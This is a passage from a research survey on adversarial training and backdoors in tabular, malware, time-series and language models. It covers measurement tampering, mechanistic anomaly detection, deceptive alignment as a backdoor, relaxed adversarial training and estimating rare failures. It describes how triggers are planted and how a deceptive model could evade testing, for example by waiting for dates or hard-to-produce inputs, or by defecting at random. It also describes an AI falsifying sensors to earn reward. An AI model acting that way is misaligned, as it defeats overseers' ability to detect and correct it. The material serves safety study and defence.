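The PGD examples in the malware comparison may have suited the classifier badly. It was a random forest, which has no useful gradient, so the examples came from a separate neural network. But the genetic search, which needed no gradient, failed too. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes a more basic problem, which is that nobody can reliably turn a list of altered features back into a working program. A change to the program can also alter features that the attacker never meant to touch. The paper therefore favours generating adversarial malware by modifying the programs themselves.

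In network traffic, breaking the relationships between columns seems to matter less. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) checked eight formulas that connect the columns of a traffic dataset. Making the adversarial rows obey them changed the worst-case detection rate only from 90.9% to 94.3% for one neural network and from 94.6% to 93.2% for another. But resistance to small changes in familiar attacks gave little protection against new ones. On kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, the same networks' average detection rates were 68.5 and 70.4 percentage points lower.

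### Robust accuracy and clean accuracy

TabularBench compares five neural network designs on five tasks, with and without adversarial training. It tests them with the *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which combines a gradient search with a genetic search and counts only rows that obey the rules. The attack targets one class, such as phishing addresses or loans that will not be repaid. Robust accuracy is the share of that class that the model classifies correctly under attack, while clean accuracy covers both classes.

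| Task | Network | Robust accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 94.0% → 93.1% |
| Phishing addresses | TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 70.0% |
| Credit scoring | TabTransformer | 7.9% → 70.3% | 63.3% → 59.0% |
| Credit scoring | STG | 53.6% → 12.1% | 64.6% → 78.8% |
| Botnet traffic | VIME | 40.8% → 94.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
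| Survival in intensive care | TabTransformer | 45.9% → 65.1% | 81.0% → 79.4% |

TabNet reached 91.8% robust accuracy on phishing, apparently the best result, by classifying most addresses as phishing, including about 59% of the legitimate ones. A model that classified every address as phishing would have a robust accuracy of 100%. The opposite happened to STG on credit scoring. After adversarial training, it recognised only 17% of the bad loans, and its clean accuracy rose because 80% of the loans in the data are good. On tables with one attacked class, robust accuracy and clean accuracy mean little unless they are read together.

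Adding computer-generated rows to the training data often prevents these failures. With most of the generators that Simonetto and colleagues tried, adversarially trained TabNet reached a clean accuracy of about 85% to 87% on phishing, but one generator lowered it to 50.4%. No generator was best on every task. The simplest, which mixes half the columns of one row with half the columns of another from the same class, was often the most effective for robustness.

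The benchmark's malware-detection networks kept a robust accuracy of at least 93% even with ordinary training. This shouldn't reassure an antivirus company much, because the attack made only small changes to the features. AIMED made far larger changes to real programs, and about a quarter of the altered programs got past an ordinary random forest.

Recent work on other tabular models also reports gains. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) used large language models to choose which features of an app to change. Adding 200 of the resulting examples to the training data, labelled as malicious, cut the attack's success rate by more than 30% on average across three detectors. *DeepTrust* (2025) adapts adversarial training to Android features that can only be 0 or 1.

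Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied models that read a set of labelled example rows, called the context, each time they make predictions. Gradually replacing those rows with adversarial versions made the models more robust without changing their weights. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 38 studies that proposed attacks on tables and found that half tested no defence. Adversarial training or a variant of it appeared in 18 of the others.

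### Why decision trees need other methods

Many systems that work on tables use random forests or boosted trees such as XGBoost, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds. If a tree checks whether a computer sent more than 6,500 bytes, raising the total from 6,000 to 6,400 changes nothing, but raising it to 6,600 may change the prediction. The output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

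Tree models are still vulnerable to attack. In 2015, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* found boosted trees even easier to fool than neural networks. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show that a poorly chosen attack can hide this weakness. Averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, an XGBoost phishing detector's accuracy was 98.0% against an attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input, but 36.2% against Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

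Square Attack can also supply training examples. Rajhans and Khawarev added altered rows equal to 25% of the training set and retrained each model. XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 37.2% to 75.5% on phishing, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A random forest for intrusion detection improved from 18.4% to 34.0%, but still classified only 7% of rows correctly at the largest perturbation budget. The phishing random forest fell from 76.9% to 72.0%, perhaps because the training changes were too large for a model that was already fairly robust. The perturbations could break rules between columns, so the intrusion-detection figures include traffic that could not exist.

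Another approach accounts for the attacker while growing each tree. *Treant* (2019) chooses questions that minimise the loss under attack instead of the ordinary loss. Each new branch can give the attacker a new way to reach the wrong answer, so the algorithm accepts a branch only if it doesn't allow a better attack than before. This follows the same min-max idea as adversarial training, but without gradients.

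### Backdoors in tables and malware detectors

The results so far all concern adversarial examples. Backdoors in tables are a separate problem, and they are easy to plant. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi and Meyer (2020) used tools that explain a classifier's predictions to choose influential features and values for a trigger. In this clean-label attack, harmless programs containing the trigger enter the training data, and malware containing it can then pass as harmless. The researchers built a tool that adds the trigger to Windows programs without breaking them.

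Later attacks target other kinds of tabular data. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues planted clean-label backdoors in traffic classifiers with very little poisoned data. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) introduced Tabdoor, which works against neural networks and XGBoost. *CatBack* (2025) handles tables that mix numbers and categories, and reports better results than Tabdoor, especially on complex datasets.

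Nassiri and colleagues planted a backdoor in two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, by poisoning their context rather than their training data. They set certain columns to an extreme value in 10 of 2,000 example rows and labelled those rows harmless. Malicious traffic with the same values then passed as harmless 95.92% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.72% with TabICL. The attack succeeded 0% of the time against XGBoost in the same experiment, but this doesn't show whether trees resist backdoors, because they trained XGBoost on clean rows.

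Defences against these backdoors mostly filter the data or repair the model. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) groups similar training rows and isolates suspicious groups, which works for boosted trees as well as neural networks. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses clean data to repair a trained malware-detection network. It finds the weights that matter most for imitating the backdoored network's internal activity, then repeatedly pushes those weights in the opposite direction during further training.

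On Windows malware, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. The repair reduced this to between 15% and 18%, well above the "almost 0%" in the paper's abstract, and clean accuracy fell from about 99% to 96.5%. On Android malware, the backdoor still worked between 0.89% and 13.26% of the time after the repair.

Nguyen and colleagues call adversarial training a popular defence against backdoors in malware classifiers, but all five methods they compare with their own fine-tune the model on clean data. No one in this literature seems to have trained a tabular model adversarially and then tested the trigger on it.

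The image results give reasons to doubt that adversarial training would work as well on tables. Nassiri and colleagues used a trigger value ten standard deviations from the average, while their largest adversarial perturbation was half a standard deviation. A trigger that large resembles the pasted patches that adversarial training made stronger in Weng and colleagues' experiments. Repairing a finished model with adversarial rows might work better, but only if the search finds changes similar to the trigger, and the malware experiments show how easily a search through features can miss what an attacker does to a real program. With a foundation model, the backdoor comes from poisoned rows in the context, which retraining the weights would leave in place.

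## Does it help when a model depends on measurements?

An outside attacker or the AI system itself may falsify measurements, and the two cases need different defences. In the first case, the attacker alters sensor readings that a model takes as input, such as radio signals, power-grid data or heart traces. Adversarial training is a common defence here, but there seems to be no published test of it against backdoors in forecasting models. In the second case, called measurement tampering, a trainer uses measurements to judge whether an AI system has achieved a goal, and the system falsifies them instead of achieving it. Adversarial training is poorly suited to this because the training labels would come from the same measurements, which may be false.

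### What a realistic attack on sensors looks like

Sensor readings, like the columns of a table, have to agree with one another and obey physics. Suppose water flows into a tank at 10 litres a minute and out at 8, and a gauge shows the volume rising by 2 litres a minute. An attacker who shifts each reading separately might report 11 in, 7 out and a rise of 1. But those flows imply a rise of 4, so a simple check would expose the attack.

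Readings of 9.5, 8.5 and 1 would pass the check, but only an attacker who controls all three sensors can produce them. An attacker who controls only the gauge can't move it further than the sensors' normal error without contradicting the flow meters. A realistic perturbation set therefore looks something like this:

S = { δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε, δᵢ = 0 for every sensor out of reach, and g(x + δ) ≤ τ }

Here g measures how far the readings disagree (the absolute value of inflow minus outflow minus rise), and τ is the disagreement that ordinary sensor error would explain.

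Attacks on time series face further limits. A sudden spike may look suspicious in a slowly changing signal, so some attacks penalise changes that aren't smooth. The attacker may also have to act before later readings exist. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BACKTIME* that someone falsifying live traffic data must choose each false value using only past data, whereas an image attacker can see the whole picture first.

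*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) reports that researchers who defend time-series classifiers have relied mainly on adversarial training. To reduce computation, it proposes training on altered copies of the data without searching for the worst alteration. The most demanding of five such methods took 14.07% more computation than ordinary training, and a combination of methods took less than a third of the computation of PGD training. These figures don't measure how well the methods protect a classifier.

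Dyrmishi and colleagues trained botnet detectors on impossible records generated with PGD. This protected the detectors against the realistic attack because PGD happened to move the records in nearly the same direction as that attack did. An attacker who has to change several sensors together may move the readings in a different direction from PGD, and the training might then no longer protect the model.

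### Backdoors in forecasting models

Early backdoor attacks on time-series models targeted classifiers. One attack, BackTransfer, added triangular waves to the signals and changed their labels. Lin and colleagues extended the idea to forecasting, where the attacker wants the model to predict a particular curve. In their example, traffic lights follow a forecast, so a false forecast could cause congestion.

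Their attack, BackTime, alters two consecutive stretches of the training data. Suppose a road sensor has counted 200 vehicles. The attacker replaces the next four readings with a trigger, such as 205, 195, 204 and 196, and the seven after that with the desired curve, perhaps 210, 220, 230, 240, 230, 220 and 210. A model trained on this data learns to predict the curve after the trigger. A neural network designs each trigger from the preceding data, within a fixed limit, and is trained to make the ups and downs cancel out so that the trigger resembles ordinary noise. The attacker poisons the moments that a clean model predicts worst, because backdoors are easiest to implant there.

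Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the time points and 30% of the variables in five datasets of road traffic, weather and electrical equipment. On one traffic dataset, the average gap between the forecasts and the attacker's curve was 35.62 for clean models on clean inputs and 17.52 for backdoored models on inputs with the trigger. The error on clean data rose only from 17.27 to 18.23. Random triggers also reduced the gap, to 21.99, so much of the effect on this dataset came from overwriting the training data rather than from careful trigger design.

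The researchers then tried to find the poisoned segments with two anomaly detectors. The detectors' area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was between 0.50 and 0.65, mostly close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The researchers did not test adversarial training. BackTime controls forecasts of 12 steps, and *BadTime* (2025) extends such attacks to 720 steps.

The image results don't settle whether adversarial training would remove these backdoors. BackTime's triggers are small, and adversarial training removed many small image triggers but not Grond's. In forecasting, the defender would also be training the model to predict the attacker's curve robustly, because the poisoned data includes that curve in the future values the model learns to predict.

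### The diamond and the sensors

Measurement tampering needs no outside attacker. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its trainers reward actions after which the diamond still appears on camera. The system can get this reward by stopping a thief, or by letting the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake.

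To choose its actions, the model needs to predict what the cameras will show. A very good predictor would have to represent whether someone has tampered with the cameras or swapped the diamond, because either would affect what the cameras show. The trainers want to extract that information, but if they train the model to answer "Is the diamond still there?", they have to grade its answers from the camera images. A model that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe gets the same grades as one that reports the truth.

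Extra sensors would make tampering harder. The trainers might also hope that hidden tampering resembles the clumsy kind that people can spot. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases in which ARC expects both approaches to fail.

### Why adversarial training fits badly

Adversarial training needs a label that stays correct after the input is altered, as it does when a photograph is changed slightly. In the vault, the label comes from the cameras. If the search finds an action that swaps the diamond for a good fake, the cameras still show a diamond, so the action is labelled "safe" and the model learns to call a theft safe. Training the system that takes the actions could be worse. The search would look for situations in which the system fails, but it would detect only failures that the cameras reveal, so training would correct clumsy tampering while rewarding tampering that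 fools the cameras.

Labelled examples of tampering would solve this by turning the task into ordinary supervised learning, as *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes for anomalies in general. But ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* says that a key difficulty is the lack of sophisticated tampering attempts to train on.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this shortage. A reliable label would need some further measurement, such as a person's judgement, and tampering might fool that too. People may also be unable to construct successful tampering that they understand well enough to label. They could probably produce partial tampering, or train a copy of the system to tamper in a safe setting, but these examples might not resemble what a more capable system does when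 it hasn't been told to tamper.

### Redwood's benchmark

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets to test whether a detector can work without labelled examples of tampering. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that isn't used to train the detector.

| Dataset | Measurements | True answer | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The greatest shine and hardness in a simulated vault, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | Whether the diamond is still there | Programs built from 29 simple templates that never cause tampering |
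| Generated stories | What GPT-4 expects an auditor to find on a bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transactions | Whether GPT-4 judges that the AI in the story really made its profit target | Simply written stories from a smaller range of prompts |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Whether the original text met the condition for adding all three | Texts whose other rewriting rules don't closely imitate those additions |
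| Function correctness | Whether a program passes each of its tests | Whether the program is correct | Programs of at most four lines, leaving out wrong ones that pass some tests |

The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples. In the untrusted ones, all the measurements may be positive when the true answer is "no", which the researchers call a fake positive. For instance, a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

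The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Real positives make up 40% of the untrusted examples and fake positives 10%. If a defender used the measurements as labels, one in five of the untrusted examples labelled "safe" would be mislabelled.

The simplest methods train a language model on the trusted examples alone, or on the measurements from all examples. The other methods start with a model that has learned to predict the measurements. Most of them then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations:

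- **Evidence of tampering.** The probe learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict one another. The researchers hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model to tampering that only partly worked.
- **Dirtiness.** The probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
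- **Concept erasure.** The method removes the direction in the activations that best reflects whether all measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** The whole model keeps learning to predict individual measurements, but learns to predict "all positive" without the untrusted examples where that is the case.

Concept erasure replaces the activations z with

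z′ = z − (z · n) n

where n is a vector of length 1. It points from the average activations of untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement towards the average for those with only positive ones. After the change, a probe can't simply read off what the measurements will be.

The ceiling is the performance of a probe or model trained on the true answers.

### How close the methods came

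Roger and colleagues measured the probability that a detector gives a random real positive a higher score than a random fake one. On the diamond dataset, this probability was 0.93 for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. The detectors performed similarly on kinds of action that the researchers had left out of training.

They give conflicting accounts of how close this came to the ceiling. In their results section, they write that no method came close on the diamond dataset, but in their summary of the datasets, they write that four methods nearly matched the ceiling. In a separate post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they conclude that no method did nearly as well as training on the true answers.

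On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but fell far short of the almost perfect ceiling. Some methods trained only on trusted examples scored worse than chance because they had learned a feature that was associated with the wrong answer on the harder stories. On text properties, the evidence probe beat the simple methods but again fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the simple ones, and even training on the true answers worked poorly.

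The evidence probe relies on failed tampering leaving signs. If a thief disables one camera but forgets the other, the contradiction between them is strong evidence of tampering. In the function dataset, contradictory measurements are only weak evidence, because a program that passes three tests and fails two is probably just wrong. They are also weak evidence in the text properties dataset, where measurements can disagree by chance.

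The researchers wrote the tampering in these datasets themselves or had a language model generate it, and none of it was an attempt to avoid detection. A system trained against a detector might learn to tamper in ways that the detector misses. Defenders may also lack suitable measurements. A reader commenting on the team's *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* post doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do.

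### Detecting an unusual reason for a usual answer

Another approach is to ask why the model expects to see a diamond. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the normal reason is that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond between two frames of video, the picture stays the same for a different reason. ARC hopes that the model's internal processing also differs, so that a detector can flag the case without prior examples of that kind of theft.

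Backdoors are a convenient test of this idea because the trigger makes a model reach its answer through an abnormal mechanism. ARC expects it to be far easier to recognise a triggered input than to find a backdoor without one. But in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC considers the possibility that no efficient method can tell some mechanisms apart.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on language models trained to answer correctly when the prompt named someone like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named someone like "Bob". They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could flag Bob-like behaviour on harder questions. A typical detector measured how far a new example's activations were from the average for the trusted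 examples, using the same kind of covariance formula that *Checkerboard* uses to score image triggers.

The best detector, which could also use unlabelled test examples, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Many scores on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks were close to chance. Detection usually became harder when the researchers used more names, which suggests that detectors had partly been recognising the name "Alice" instead of a different way of reasoning.

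Activations can also be made to look normal on purpose. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing them. They make many small random changes to the model's weights w and record how the loss on each example rises and falls. Their basic score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr( L(z; w), L(x, ŷ; w) )

where ŷ is the answer the original model gave for x. If a change to the weights makes the model worse at recognising trusted birds, it should also make it less sure about a new picture of a bird. A car that the model calls a bird because of a trigger depends on different weights, so its loss should follow a different course. A low score therefore signals an anomaly.

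For image backdoors, the researchers used a rating that rises when a defence lowers attack success and falls when it reduces clean accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5% of the data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93. The best rival averaged 0.83, and I-BAU, which repairs models with adversarial examples, averaged 0.78. The comparison favours detectors somewhat, because the researchers gave each one the threshold with the highest rating, and a real defender couldn't find that threshold without knowing which inputs had triggers. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the new method's average dropped to 0.63.

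The new method also worked on language models. In one test, a model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The method's AUROC was 0.98, while four detectors that compare activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. It scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors. Nobody had trained that model to evade the new method, so this wasn't an adaptive attack on it.

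Keenan and colleagues tested their method on backdoors, adversarial examples and quirky models, but not on Redwood's tampering datasets. The method also separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, which is useful in a general alarm. The tampering datasets pose an extra difficulty because a detector has to accept an action that protects the diamond, even if it looks nothing like the trusted examples.

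## Why is it hard to find the inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves?

A deceptive model would behave well until it had good evidence that its trainers could no longer correct it, and the trainers may be unable to fake that evidence. Adversarial training can correct a failure only after someone has found an input that causes it, so it could leave the model's hidden behaviour untouched. Researchers have proposed describing the dangerous inputs without producing them, which would require a deep understanding of the model's internals. They have also tried to estimate, without finding any failures, how often a model would fail, but in tests published in 2024 this did worse than searching for failures.

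### Deceptive alignment as a kind of backdoor

The term "deceptive alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper considers a model whose objective differs from the one its trainers reward, and which expects them to modify it if it pursues its own objective openly. Such a model would do what the trainers reward for as long as they could modify it. It would also watch its inputs for signs that training was over, when it could safely pursue its own objective.

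ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses the term "defection trigger" for an input on which a deceptive model misbehaves, and compares it to the trigger of a backdoor. The deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored model, and a model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the clean one.

The analogy is flawed mainly because no attacker chose the defection trigger. The attacker in the BadNets experiments picked a yellow square, knew how to produce one, and had to put poisoned pictures into the training data, where a defender might find them. Ordinary training on unpoisoned data could produce a deceptive model. Its trigger might be any input from which the model infers that it has left its training environment, rather than a fixed pattern.

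ARC treats the training process as the attacker, and admits that the comparison is awkward. An attacker without limits always defeats the defence, but any particular limit may be unrealistic. For example, ARC's formal results assume a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on careful reasoning.

### What the search misses

If the search finds no input on which the model misbehaves, the trainer has nothing to correct. But a failed search can't show that no such input exists, because there are far too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.

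Images also have an enormous number of possible variations, but the gradient guides the search through them, and the results of Mu and colleagues suggest that a change partly resembling the trigger has part of the trigger's effect. If a model misbehaves only when it sees one complete piece of evidence, a partial match might have no effect and so give the search nothing to follow. ARC adds that users will try things the testers never considered, and that some will search for failures with more resources than the testers had.

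A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the date as an example. If a model learned from web text written before 2030, an input dated 2030 is a good sign that training has ended. A tester can use a false date, but only if they realise that the date matters. A more cautious model might also check for a plausible year of news before misbehaving.

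Even if the trainers removed every detectable difference between tests and real use, a model could misbehave at random on a small share of inputs and hope to get through training. Hubinger calculates the risk for a model that behaves well on all n training inputs and then receives m inputs in deployment. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, and each input carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

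m / (m + n + 1)

After a million training inputs without a failure, the risk of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs, 50% over the next million and 91% over the next ten million. Hubinger considers the assumption about failure rates behind these figures pessimistic. But the risk would be almost the same if a model deliberately chose its failure rate to maximise its chance of passing training and then misbehaving. It would be m / (m + n), where n is the number of training inputs and m is the number of inputs after training.

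Finding some of the failures doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A model can avoid the trainer's penalty by giving up the bad behaviour or by getting better at telling tests from real use, and its training score is the same either way. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training has in at least one case strengthened a deceptive backdoor that researchers had planted.

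### Planted deception and deception that arises by itself

Researchers can plant backdoors to study hidden behaviour without waiting for a deceptive model to appear. If a training method fails to remove a planted backdoor, it can't be relied on to remove every hidden behaviour. It is much less clear what that failure implies about deception that nobody planted.

A planted backdoor comes from training a model directly on the bad behaviour. In deceptive alignment, the model develops that behaviour without being taught it, as a means to some further goal. These different origins could produce quite different mechanisms in the network, and how easily later training removes a behaviour depends on its mechanism.

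The experiment could also be run in reverse, with researchers teaching a model to be kind whenever a trigger appears, then training it to be unkind on other inputs. If the triggered kindness survived, few people would conclude that training can't make a kind model unkind.

Deception that arises on its own could be harder to remove than a planted backdoor. The backdoor is an exception to otherwise normal behaviour, so methods that favour simpler or more regular models may work against it. ARC worries that many such methods would favour a deceptive model, because planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than the alternatives.

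A naturally deceptive model could also be easier to detect than one with a planted backdoor. A model learns to plan on training inputs, so some of the reasoning behind its deception should already be running during training, where the right tools might reveal it. Until researchers have a naturally deceptive model to study, planted backdoors may still be the most direct evidence available, but they aren't enough to determine which of these differences matters more.

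### A trigger that nobody can write down

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came up with an example in which even a perfect understanding of the model would not reveal the input that makes it misbehave. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two large primes whose product is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge.

Checking factors is much easier than finding them. One multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 alone takes a series of trial divisions. When the product has 617 digits, a computer can still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but nobody has publicly found them by any method.

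Suppose that an adversary can read and understand the model's entire program. It finds a step that multiplies numbers from the input and compares the result with RSA-2048, and it sees that a match leads to bad behaviour. The adversary then knows what kind of input it needs, but it would have to factor RSA-2048 to write one. Close guesses don't help, because a number with most of the right digits still fails the check. The model only has to check factors that someone else supplies, which is easier. If somebody publishes the factors after deployment, they may appear in the model's input and trigger the bad behaviour.

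The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Hubinger also suggests a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture still unproved in 2019. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, but an adversary at that time could not even have shown that an input containing such a proof existed.

Factoring RSA-2048 may become feasible. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports using the AI model Claude in September 2026 to factor an 896-bit number from the same challenge. On 1 December, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that it was about 35 billion times harder to factor with the standard method. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but that there was no public evidence for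 it.

A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If the factors of RSA-2048 became public, testers could include them in their prompts, but the example would work just as well with a harder puzzle.

A real deceptive model would probably not rely on number theory, but it could misbehave only after future events that testers can't predict in enough detail to fake. This creates a less extreme version of the same problem.

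### Describing the inputs instead of producing them

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, and this description is called a pseudo-input. For example, it can write "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if the overseer expects unacceptable behaviour.

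For this to work, the adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if there is one, and a good model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. Some pseudo-inputs make the second requirement impossible to meet. No model can behave acceptably on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the description already assumes that the model fails.

Christiano's version therefore restricts which descriptions the adversary may use. Hubinger allows very general descriptions, but weights each one by how likely such inputs are in deployment. The penalty for a model M is

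L(M) = P( α(x) | x ∼ deploy ) · P( C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy )

Here x is an input the model receives in deployment, α(x) means x fits the adversary's description, and C(M, x) means the model behaves unacceptably on x. The overseer estimates both probabilities.

Suppose the overseer expects one input in a million to contain the factors of RSA-2048, and believes that the model would misbehave on 90% of those. The penalty is 0.000001 × 0.9, or nine in ten million. A good model also no longer gets a large penalty for the description about killing everyone. The probability of misbehaviour on an input that fits this description is 1, but the probability of getting such an input is close to zero, because hardly any real input would have that effect.

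If the estimates are right, the penalty can't be higher than the model's true failure rate. It will be lower if the description leaves out some of the ways the model can fail.

The difficulty has now moved from the adversary to the overseer. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write, so it has to predict the behaviour from the model's internals. According to Hubinger, it would help to know:

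- what the model knows about the world, including facts that it uses but doesn't state
- which conditions its decisions depend on most
- what it would broadly do in situations that nobody can construct
- what it is looking for in a plan, if it searches through possible plans

Researchers might get this information by inspecting a finished model, by rewarding transparency during training, or by designing a network whose parts have separate, known functions. Hubinger expects some combination of these to be necessary.

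The overseer should be uncertain by default, so that a bad model can't pass just because nobody understands it. But this means the overseer also has to understand a good model before passing it. Hubinger considers the most critical condition to be that there is a model that does its job well, that training can find without too much extra effort, and whose internals are clear enough for the overseer to conclude that it is safe. If transparency reduces performance too much, developers will have a safe method that produces no competitive models.

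It is also unclear who could oversee a very capable model. Hubinger suggests an "amplified" version of the model, such as a person who can consult it while overseeing it. But if the model is deceptive, its advice may be too.

A possible solution is to have an earlier, trusted version of the model check the later ones. If it finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and training can restart from just before that. This works only if the model can't learn to fool the earlier version between checks.

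Using the overseer's verdict as a training signal may also teach the model internals that only look acceptable when inspected with the overseer's tools. One reply is that the tools only need to work before the model becomes deceptive, when the problem is ordinary overfitting rather than a model trying to fool them.

### Estimating failure without finding a case

ARC wants to know how likely a failure is, even if nobody can say which input would cause it. A team of testers has some process for producing inputs, and that process has some probability of producing a catastrophic one, even if it never does so in practice. ARC tries to estimate

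P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x ∼ D

where D is the distribution of inputs that the testers' process produces, and C is a detector that returns 1 if the model's action is catastrophic.

Suppose the detector responds only when an action scores too high in 20 respects at once. Researchers look inside the model and find 20 features, one behind each high score, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

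(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

If a model misbehaves only when 20 features are all active, and each feature is active on 1 in 100 inputs, then an input that triggers the misbehaviour has a probability of 1 in 10^40, assuming the features are independent. Nobody would find such an input by sampling, but we can estimate its probability by measuring how often each feature is active on ordinary inputs. The estimate depends heavily on independence, because if the 20 features always appeared together, the true probability would be 1 in 100.

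ARC argues that even rough estimates of a model's risk of catastrophic action could expose a deceptive model. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model is very unlikely to take one by accident, while a deceptive model sometimes chooses one deliberately. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests should occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Its estimated risk should therefore be much higher than a benign model's, even if both are tiny. The argument depends on a detector with at least some chance of noticing the catastrophe, and ARC does not yet know how to build one that is reliable enough.

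One way to make such estimates is to work through the network layer by layer, starting with the averages and covariances of the inputs and approximating how each layer changes them. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it loses track of how the network computed each value. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, compute it again in the next layer, and check whether the two answers match. They always match, but a method that can't follow the function treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

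*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested simpler methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token when given random text of a certain kind. Each could run the model about 65,000 times, according to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton measured with many more samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In 65,000 runs, plain sampling would produce even the most likely of these tokens less than once on average.

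Some of the methods used importance sampling, which draws text from a different distribution that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. Each text x that produces the token is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the original and new distributions. If 2% of the new texts produce the token, and each of those texts is a million times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.02 × 0.000001, or two in 100 million.

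The other methods used activation extrapolation, which works even if the model outputs the target token on none of the samples. The simplest one measures how far the token's score falls below the highest score on each sample and fits a bell curve to these gaps. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the token gets the highest score only when the gap shrinks by five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. A more sophisticated method splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand real samples give a million artificial ones.

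| Method | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the probability of each input token separately | Importance sampling | Best on the smaller models |
| Change whole texts step by step, guided by gradients | Importance sampling | Best on the larger models |
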